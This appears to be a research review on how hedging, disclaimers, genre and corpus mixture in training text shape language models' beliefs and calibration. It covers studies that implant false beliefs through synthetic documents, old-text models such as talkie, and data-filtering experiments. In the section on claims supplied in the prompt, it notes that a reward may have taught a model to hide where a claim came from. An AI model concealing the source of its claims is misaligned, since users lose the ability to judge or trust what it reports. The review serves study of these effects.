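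An instruction to pretend did keep the model from believing false claims when it was part of example chats. The researchers trained the model on chats containing the claims, and in each one they told it that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer sided with the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief without always preventing it.

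An explicit warning at the top of a document leaves most beliefs intact, but a hedge such as "perhaps" might still have an effect because it sits next to the claim, and a model learning to predict the sentence has to predict both the hedge and the claim. The warning may also have lowered the model's confidence without changing its answers, which these tests would largely miss.

The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web pages do, apparently because the model that wrote them treated the claims as odd. When the researchers asked the models trained on these documents whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. They had learned from the documents' tone to associate the claim with surprise, but they still treated it as true.

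### Formal style with and without a rival claim

Formal text influenced models more than casual text did in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but prestigious names in the synthetic documents made no difference. The simplest explanation is that Li's models were trained on two equally common versions of a claim, so a small advantage in style could determine which one they learned. The synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so there was no competing version against which a source's prestige could matter.

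That explanation needs some qualification, because three of the four kinds of implanted claim conflicted with what the model had learned during pretraining. If signs of reliability matter only when there is a conflict, they should matter most for the claims that conflict most strongly with pretraining. The results for disclaimers fit this prediction, since disclaimers weakened belief only in the egregious claims. However, belief in the plausible claims was already close to its maximum on some tests, and a slight weakening might not show after 40,000 documents. Li's preference score, by contrast, registered even the smallest difference in probability.

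The two studies also changed different things. Swapping one institution's name for another does not change a document's style. Replacing technical language is the edit most like a move from formal to casual writing, and it did weaken belief. The results are therefore closer than they first appear, and the presence or absence of a competing claim probably explains part of the remaining difference. A direct test would train one model on two contradictory sets of synthetic documents, equal in number, with well-known institutions in only one set.

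### Reactions that imply a belief

Opinionated text often leaves its main assumption unstated. Someone who greets a new tax with "here we go again" takes a view of taxes for granted. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether a model can pick up such an assumption, although the beliefs used were about the self.

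They based their design on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the theory, a few core beliefs about oneself shape what a person notices, how they explain events and how they react to them. The team chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites.

For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The team then trained six versions of each of ten open models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters), one on each belief's reactions.

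To test the models, they used a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians. Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's choice is the reply $r$ with the highest average log-probability per token, given the situation and question $c$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln P(r \mid c)}{n}$$

where $P(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole reply and $n$ is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by $n$ keeps long replies from losing simply because they contain more tokens.

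The training replies were all immediate thoughts, while the 60 items behind the main results covered general descriptions of oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Each item had six options, so before training the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training on a belief raised its share by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

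Wu's team checked whether the models had only learned to prefer familiar wording. None of the questionnaire's replies appeared in the training text, and only 1.7% shared a five-word sequence with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, items shifted more when their matching reply more distinctly resembled the training text, but the third with the least such resemblance still shifted by 15 points, compared with 39 for the third with the most.

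Training seems to have shifted the models towards specific beliefs, rather than just making them gloomier or more cheerful. A general change in mood would have led them to choose the three beliefs of the trained kind equally often, at 33.3% each. Instead, the trained belief took 46.4% to 51.9% of those choices, except when the models were trained on "unlovable", which raised the choice of "worthless" more than that of "unlovable". Clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the intended answers also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

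The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer. The shift was 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half, so the effect did not depend on sentences that nearly gave the belief away. Even the harder sentences contained some clues, though.

A further check weakens the case for calling this a belief. When the team subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something," the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same kind. Much of the effect is evidently a general tendency to produce certain sentences, whatever the situation.

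### Less confidence with similar knowledge

The more useful results on certainty come from tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. For one pair of Llama models, the probabilities were 9.8% for the "incapable" version and 3.1% for the "capable" one.

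The "incapable" versions also reported less confidence than the "capable" ones, by 0.73 to 2.33 points on a scale from 1 to 9, while their accuracy on a separate set of factual questions was 0.5 to 4 percentage points lower. The gap in confidence between "worthless" and "worthy" models was similar, at 1.39 to 2.45 points, so confidence seems to depend more on the negative tone than on any specific belief about competence.

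This is direct evidence that expressive text can change the confidence a model expresses without changing its knowledge much. It doesn't show whether calibration improved, because lower confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. Both versions compared were also trained, so the gap between them combines the effects of negative and positive training.

The same study varied the framing while keeping the sentences fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift depended on whose words they were:

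| Presentation of the same sentences | Shift towards the trained belief |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

The order was the same for two other models. Presenting the sentences as teaching material halved their effect, though the format changed along with the speaker. Forum posts in a pretraining corpus are other people's words, so the second row is probably a better guide to their influence than the first.

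Mixing beliefs also weakened the effect. When the team replaced some replies with ones written from another negative belief, the model's preference for the original belief fell 6.2 points more than when the replacements were neutral. Contradictory biographies similarly reduced models' confidence about a person's employer.

It is unclear whether a model would learn an unstated assumption about vaccines or taxes in the same way. These experiments further trained finished assistants on small sets of chat replies, and the beliefs were about the speaker. A claim about the world would also have to compete with everything else the model had learned about the subject.

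### Claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. The training documents supported many false claims and some true ones, and each document came after the claim it supported. The model then answered questions with a new false claim in the same place.

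An answer counted only if it used the claim and did not cite the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. On questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, the model often scored close to versions trained on documents about that particular claim.

In one test, the model gave up prompted claims more readily when challenged than the separately trained versions gave up theirs. The user first asked whether the model was sure and said that reliable sources disagreed. If it held firm, the user then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt narrowed but did not close the gap. The researchers warn that this reward might only have taught the model to hide where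 the claim came from.

Two models can give the same unhedged answer but differ in how readily they abandon it when challenged. An audit that counted hedges would not detect this difference.

The documents in this study were written in six registers, including encyclopedic, journalistic and casual ones. Some stated the claim outright, while others mentioned it in passing. The main results pool all of these, so they don't show which register worked best. A final edit also removed hedging from every document. However, the researchers report that models acted on false claims more often when the claims were written in a narrative style, which is another sign that the way a claim is presented can matter.

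### How often real text hedges

Outside such experiments, the evidence on wording is mostly counts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted expressions such as "maybe" and "certainly" in collections of news, arXiv papers, Reddit comments and books. The collections differed in which expressions they used and in which percentages appeared. 100% was especially common in newspapers, which often quote people who are "100% certain", and 50% appeared more in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers.

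They then asked six commercial models exam questions and compared the ranking of expressions in the answers with the ranking in each collection. Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of expressions come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The values for words ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means about 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order. The relation was weaker for percentages, at 0.06 to 0.47.

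We would expect these correlations if models copy the wording of their training text, but they are weak evidence that models do. Ulmer and colleagues could not establish whether the models had trained on these collections. Some expressions are common in nearly all English, so a model's answers would resemble almost any large collection to some extent. Counting how often a model writes "probably" also doesn't measure how sure it is when it uses the word.

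The models' wording also changed with the situation. They almost always expressed uncertainty when they played a citizen addressing a monarch, but often left it out when they answered the same questions in a neutral setting. So hedges in the training text may teach a model as much about politeness and rank as about doubt.

### What text leaves unsaid

Writers also rarely deny things that nobody believes. Plenty of text describes where lions live, but little of it mentions that they don't live in the ocean. This seemed to explain an odd failure in the models of 2023. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 4,000 everyday facts, half of them negative. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about a fact and separately asked it to write a true sentence from keywords such as "lion", "located at" and "ocean".

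With ten examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT answered 84.7% of the negative questions correctly but wrote a suitably negative sentence only 61.4% of the time. Several models did worst at writing when the two things they had to relate often appear together in text, producing sentences such as "worms can eat birds". The researchers attributed the errors to these associations and to pretraining text containing more affirmations than denials. Adding more negative examples to the prompt helped, but the researchers did not test their explanation by training a model on text with more denials.

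The gap was already smaller in the first ChatGPT, at 85.7% against 78.4%, so it's a poor guide to current models. But it shows that the wording of a corpus can affect what a model writes more than how it answers direct questions.

### Hedges in a prompt and hedges in training

A hedge can change how a model judges a claim it is reading. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) tested three models on false climate claims that each model had correctly labelled false, between 110 and 181 per model. They reworded every claim in six uncertain ways, such as with "may", as a question or with "it is believed". The models stopped calling the claims false in about 25% of cases overall, and in around half of cases for wording like "it is believed".

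Some of those changes are reasonable, since "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true even though the earth isn't flat. Van de Sande and colleagues don't treat either label as correct for a hedged falsehood. They also counted every response other than "false" as a change, even when a model only repeated the question.

This experiment tests how models read text, and the same words could have quite a different effect in training. One reason for caution is that models trained on synthetic documents with disclaimers still learned the claims, even though they recognised the warnings when asked about them.

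None of these studies varied the amount of hedging in pretraining text and then measured the model's confidence, so one of the mixture view's main predictions still lacks a direct test. To test it, researchers could write the same claims in plain, hedged and emphatic versions, train matched models from scratch on each version, and record both the wording of the models' answers and the probability they assign to each claim.

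## Calibrated to the text or calibrated to the truth?

If more hedging in the training text made a model less confident, its calibration could get better or worse, depending on how often its answers are right. But pretraining rewards the model for matching its confidence in a continuation to how often that continuation follows in the text, regardless of whether the continuation is true.

### The lowest loss

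Suppose 100 documents answer the same yes-or-no question, 70 of them with "yes" and 30 with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.7(1-q) = 0.3q \;\Rightarrow\; q = 0.7$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is a minimum. With more than two answers, the loss is still lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the documents.

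That 0.7 is a share of assertions, not the probability of "yes" being correct, and the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If "yes" is true, a model that gave it a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39 on these documents, compared with 0.61 for a model that gave it 0.7. Further training on them would push the better-informed model's probability down toward 0.7.

A model that matches its text is also calibrated to the truth only if the answers that 70% of documents give are right 70% of the time. Suppose documents split 70 to 30 on each of ten questions, so the model has 70% confidence in each majority answer. If the majority is right on seven questions, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it is right on all ten, the model is underconfident by 30 percentage points, and if it is right on only four, the model is overconfident by 30, with the same text loss in all three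 cases.

### Three corpora

The same sum gives different results for different kinds of corpus. These document counts are invented:

| Question | Documents | "Yes" | "No" | "Experts disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people cause the warming? | 20 reference articles, 80 comment threads | 20 + 50 | 0 + 30 | 0 |
| Was drought the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse? | 20 reference articles that nearly all give one account | 19 | 1 | 0 |
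| The same question about drought | 20 reference articles that mostly report the dispute | 2 | 1 | 17 |

The three losses are

$$L_1 = -0.70 \ln q - 0.30 \ln (1-q)$$
$$L_2 = -0.95 \ln q - 0.05 \ln (1-q)$$
$$L_3 = -0.10 \ln q_{\text{yes}} - 0.05 \ln q_{\text{no}} - 0.85 \ln q_{\text{disagree}}$$

Trained on the first corpus, the model assigns a 70% probability to the claim that people caused the warming. Without the comment threads, it would assign 100%. It gives the right answer either way, but the public argument in those threads lowers its confidence by 30 points on a question that scientists regard as settled.

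The model trained on the second corpus is 95% confident in drought. Suppose a poll found that 40% of archaeologists agreed. The model would then be far more confident than the field, because the reference articles happen to follow one account. Adding 80 opinion pieces that split as the archaeologists do, with 32 for drought and 48 against, would narrow this gap by lowering the model's confidence to (19 + 32)/100, or 51%.

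With the third corpus, the model most often continues with a statement that archaeologists disagree, which is correct. But a test that offers only "yes" and "no" would not show this. The two remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.67 and 0.33, so the model would seem fairly sure about drought based on three documents. A test of contested questions therefore needs a "disputed" option.

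So opinionated text can make a model less confident than it should be about some claims, and a carefully chosen reference corpus with a single voice can make it too confident about others. Both predictions assume an idealised model that has unlimited data and exactly reproduces the share of each view in its training text.

### What real training adds

For most facts, a real model's training corpus contains only a few documents. The model may then assign an answer 70% probability because the documents disagree, or because they all agree but it has learned the fact only weakly. If the documents all agree and are right, a model that judges well how much it has learned will also be calibrated to the truth, but judging its own learning doesn't help when the documents disagree.

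Real models also generalise. When no training document contains a question in the form asked, the model has no share of answers to copy and must estimate one from related text. Generalisation can also lead a model to favour an answer beyond its share of the text, as it did in the experiments where models gave correct arithmetic some advantage over random errors.

The prompt matters too, because it carries cues about who is speaking. In the first corpus above, the answer is "yes" in all the reference articles but in only 62.5% of the comment threads. The model's confidence in "yes" would be 70% for a bare question that is equally common in both genres. By the mixture formula, it would rise to about 88% for a prompt nine times as common in reference articles as in threads. Both figures are calibrated to the text, so the model's confidence has no single value here.

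An experiment with old astronomy suggests that such cues can matter more than the claims. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, further trained Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus. Another model labelled each of its continuations by manner of explanation (celestial spheres and epicycles, or orbits) and by stance on whether the Earth moves. The training greatly increased the share of premodern explanations, but the mix of stances within each manner of explanation changed comparatively little. The model placed the Earth at the centre more often mainly because it gave premodern explanations more often.

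De Bernardis also trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on general text with modern astronomy filtered out, then trained it further on the old texts. After the further training, the share of continuations with no clear position rose from 41% to 54%, and the share that clearly favoured an Earth-centred universe fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. On the idealised account, a corpus that gives only one side should have made the model surer that the Earth stands still. This is weak evidence, since about 94% of the output was only partly coherent. But it shows one way the simple sum can fail, because a model can pick up the vocabulary of a doctrine without asserting the doctrine.

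### Calibration over the meaning of answers

The derivation treats an answer as a single choice between "yes" and "no", but a model can express the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore measures semantic calibration, which is ordinary calibration with responses grouped by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the model's confidence to be the share of responses in the largest group, and counted its answer as right if that group matched the answer key.

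Their theory starts from a simple adjustment. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of response $z$ to question $x$. For every response in the largest group, replace it with

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau}$$

and leave the other responses alone, apart from rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The value of $\tau$ depends only on how confident the model was. To lower 70% confidence to 60%, for example, $\tau$ would be the logarithm of (0.6/0.4)/(0.7/0.3), or about −0.44.

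Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy to learn, and argue that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. They have proved only weaker versions of these last two claims.

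They tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between pairs of responses made calibration much worse. The theory allows for good calibration after training on examples, because that training uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but it gives no reason to expect the same after preference training.

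Step-by-step reasoning also hurt calibration in mathematics, because a model that works through a problem can't predict its answer at the start. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led the others by only a small margin. To check the explanation, the team trained small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted poorly tended to be worse calibrated.

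None of the four question sets was built around contested questions. GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 contain math problems, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models. Each set has an answer key, and the documents in a corpus probably agree with the key on most questions. Low confidence on these questions therefore mostly reflects gaps in what a model has learned, rather than disagreement among its training documents.

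Strictly, the theory applies only when a model trains on the same distribution of questions and answers that the test uses. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is broad enough for models to behave as if this were so. They would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On such questions, much of the pretraining text repeats the misconception that the answer key marks as wrong. Their good results for base models are therefore compatible with the prediction that public argument lowers confidence on settled questions, but they don't test it.

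### Why a calibrated model invents facts

A model calibrated to its training text can produce falsehoods even when the text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They define calibration only in terms of text. The pieces of information that a calibrated model generates with probability $z$ should each make up, on average, a fraction $z$ of naturally occurring text.

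The proof assumes an ideal corpus:

- Its $n$ documents are independent samples from a source that never changes.
- Each document contains at most one such fact, and everything stated is true.
- The possible falsehoods far outnumber the facts.
- Nothing in the corpus makes one unseen claim more likely than another.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%,

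$$H \ge M - C - 300\,\frac{F}{E} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $H$ is the rate at which the model generates falsehoods, $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, $C$ is the model's miscalibration, and $F/E$ is the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods.

The reasoning starts from an old statistical result that the proportion of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. If half the documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of future documents will contain facts that the corpus lacks. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign that much probability to claims it has never encountered. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and nearly all are false. For example, with a million documents, $M$ = 0.5, $C$ = 0.05 and one fact for every 100,000 possible falsehoods, $H$ is at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.003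 − 0.007, or 44%.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can make such errors without being confident in them. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each one less than 0.3%. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Asking repeatedly would reveal this uncertainty, but a user who asks once sees only a precise date.

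The theorem has little to do with public controversies, because people write about those repeatedly, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in its corpus. The danger in a controversy is false claims that many documents repeat, which their ideal corpus leaves out. A model calibrated to the text has to reproduce these claims as often as they appear there. Kalai and Vempala note that post-training can reduce invented facts but makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

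### A corpus that ends in 1930

The difference between text and truth is easiest to see when the text is old. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a model with the same architecture on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same amount of computation.

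Talkie answers as if the world described in its sources were the present one. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about a second world war, Talkie replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then hedged by warning of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It described 2026 as a world of railways and of steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. These are single answers from the chat version, so they show its stance and wording but not the probability behind them.

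In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) sampled more systematically to prepare a study of how people see the past. They turned twelve survey questions about morals into unfinished sentences, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", and had talkie complete each one 25 times. The usual judgment in its completions was the opposite of GPT-5.5's on ten of the twelve questions. Its completions about euthanasia and the physical punishment of children were divided.

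In 94 of 300 samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of giving a verdict, so the team restricted it to two choices. Talkie didn't need this restriction, perhaps because its corpus presents these questions as settled. But GPT-5.5 has also had extensive post-training, which could explain its caution. The team chose the items because they were morally contested, and some because public opinion on them had changed a great deal, so the ten disagreements don't measure how far the models differ in general.

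Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with old Gallup polls and found the same majority on five of eight questions. The polls all date from 1935 or later, after talkie's text ends. Even a closer match wouldn't make talkie a survey of public opinion in 1930, because the people who wrote, published and had their work preserved were more literate and better connected than most. The share of documents expressing a view can also differ from the share of people who held it.

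Talkie's answers don't all reflect the same year. When asked who the president of the United States is, it may name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports another answer, that Buchanan is president and Lincoln is expected to succeed him, which was true around 1860. We would expect this variation from a model that follows the share of assertions for each answer in its training text, because the question gives no date and documents from different decades answer it differently. Adding a date to the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, since the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026) found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

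### How researchers test what an old model has learned

In an early attempt to study how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable talkie found them. The measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

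Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Later events might be harder to predict from any text, so the rise needs a control. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, makes this point about such tests in general. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) provides a control, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoffs of several old-text models but stayed fairly flat for the modern Llama 3.1 8B. However, surprise is only loosely related to disbelief. A model can assign a description low probability because of an unfamiliar name, even if it would accept the claim when asked directly.

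Talkie is also hard to compare with its twin because their corpora differ in more than date. Talkie did worse on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only about halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and poor transcription explain part of the rest. In their experiments, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Any lack of confidence that talkie shows could therefore come from transcription errors as well as from disagreement among its sources.

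The wording of a test can also favour one kind of model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. The accuracy of TypewriterLM, their own model trained on old text, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Talkie's barely changed.

### Later text in an old corpus

Some later text got into talkie's corpus despite a filter that Levine and colleagues built to keep it out. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such material can enter a corpus of old books through modern prefaces, added footnotes and wrong catalogue dates. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their own model, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a later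 volume of a series that began before 1913. The volume had been catalogued under the series' date.

Leakage appears to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. It gave correct information about 0.9% of them if errors in the year are ignored, and it never gave both correct information and the right year. But it gave both for only 34.5% of 719 events from before the cutoff, so a failure to recall an event doesn't prove that the corpus never mentions it.

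How much a leak matters depends on what else the corpus contains. A few modern documents would hardly change the shares on a question that people already argued about before 1931. But they would be the only documents about the United Nations, so the idealised model would be certain of whatever they asserted.

Post-training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues began post-training talkie with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that using the Claude models shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked events. A test of how the old text affected talkie's confidence should therefore use the base version.

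None of this work measured whether talkie's confidence in a claim matches the share of documents in its corpus that support the claim, or whether it matches the truth. Continental drift would be a good test, since geologists still disputed it in 1930 and have accepted it since the late 1960s. Researchers could ask talkie and its twin how likely it is that the continents have moved, and compare each model's answer with the share of documents in that model's corpus that support the idea.

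A series of models with different cutoffs would allow a finer test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of pre-1918 Polish and models trained on it, lists several such series. Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT has a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT's checkpoints span 2012, when physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson and settled a long-standing question within months. Later training text would still have included older documents that call the particle hypothetical, so a model that followed the share of documents supporting each view would have become sure that the particle exists more slowly than physicists did.

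## Do curated factual corpora change calibration or only knowledge?

Developers usually try to improve a pretraining corpus by keeping the web pages that most resemble textbooks and discarding many of the others. They judge the result by how well a model trained on it does in exams. A higher score shows that the model answers more questions correctly, but not that its confidence is better founded. If reference texts rarely disagree with one another, training on more of them could make a model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Several recent experiments changed the mixture of training text and measured the effect, but only one set out to study calibration.

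### Sorting the web by format

Web pages come with no genre labels. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. They had the large model Llama 3.1 405B label 80,000 pages and trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier's format label matched the large model's on 91.8% of pages where the large model's confidence was at least 75%. Its confidence was lower on about a fifth of pages.

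Some of the formats roughly separate opinionated from encyclopedic text. A "knowledge article" has a neutral, objective style and comes from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or another reputable source. A "personal blog" typically relates one person's experiences and opinions. "Comment section" also covers discussion forums, because the labelling model did not reliably distinguish the two. Editorials are harder to isolate, since they share the "nonfiction writing" label with long reads, obituaries and memoirs.

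Wettig and colleagues labelled a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens, then checked which formats two popular quality filters would select from it. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by how educational they seem. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Cleaned web | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
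| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Blogs, comments and reviews make up 33.1% of the cleaned web, and knowledge articles and academic writing make up 6.3%. Many blog posts don't argue for anything, so 33.1% is only a rough upper estimate of the opinionated text in those three formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter lowers the first group to 20.8% and raises the second to 24.9%. The DCLM filter raises both, to 39.6% and 11.8%.

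A curated corpus isn't necessarily less opinionated. Even the FineWeb-Edu filter doubles the share of the category that contains editorials. It also changes the subject matter, raising science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8% and cutting entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. If a model trained on the filtered text became more confident, either change could be the cause.

### Changing the shares

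Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different data mixtures to find better proportions. They used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, a four-option exam across many subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. They then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and tested them on nine benchmarks.

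| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web | 30.3% | 51.6% |
| Reweighted by format | 31.7% | 53.4% |
| Reweighted by topic | 31.4% | 53.7% |
| Reweighted by both | 32.7% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, reweighted by both | 34.2% | 56.2% |

Another of their tests comes closer to isolating genre. They built a corpus with the same mix of formats as the FineWeb-Edu selection but picked the pages within each format at random. This raised the MMLU score to 32.8%, which is 63% of the filter's gain, but produced only a third of the filter's gain in the average score. Matching the mix of topics as well raised that third to 84%. Much of the filter's effect on exam scores therefore comes from choosing different kinds of page, and less from choosing better pages of the same kind.

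The mixture predicted to be best for MMLU alone has six times as much academic writing as the cleaned web but, surprisingly, also slightly more text from personal blogs (26.4% of the mixture) and comment sections (8.7%). The reductions are mostly in product pages and news. Wettig and colleagues warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise, so this is weak evidence that blogs help. Still, their search found no reason to remove everyday opinion to teach exam knowledge.

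They didn't measure confidence in answers, but they reported perplexity on held-out pages from the cleaned web, which measures how well a model's probabilities fit ordinary web text (lower is better). Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on the cleaned web and 14.7 for the one trained on the FineWeb-Edu selection. It was 12.3 for a model trained on randomly picked pages with the same mix of formats as that selection. As one would expect, heavy filtering made the model fit ordinary web text less well, while changing only the mix of formats had little effect. These figures don't show which model's confidence better matches its accuracy.

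### More facts and lower loss

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) varied the share of documents rich in factual knowledge. Their standard mixture contained 58% such documents and 20% documents with code. They made other versions with knowledge-rich shares from 22% to 85%, and trained 16 models on each with the same amount of computation.

As the share of knowledge-rich text rose, the models' loss on held-out factual questions generally fell, meaning that they gave the right answers more probability. This trend was noisier than the one for code. The best model size for a fixed amount of computation also grew. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to hold them. They identified knowledge-rich text roughly, by its source, and could vary the mixture only at the smallest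 of their nine compute budgets.

This is good evidence that factual text adds knowledge, and it is tempting to treat the lower loss as evidence of better calibration too. But loss can fall while calibration gets worse. Take two invented models that answer yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Share right | Confidence in every answer | Average loss | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on less factual text | 70% | 70% | −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 | None |
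| Trained on more factual text | 90% | 99% | −0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01 = 0.47 | 9 points |

The second model has the lower loss because it knows more, even though it is overconfident and the first isn't. To separate knowledge from calibration, we need the model's confidence in each answer it chose, right or wrong, but Roberts and colleagues report only the loss on the right answers.

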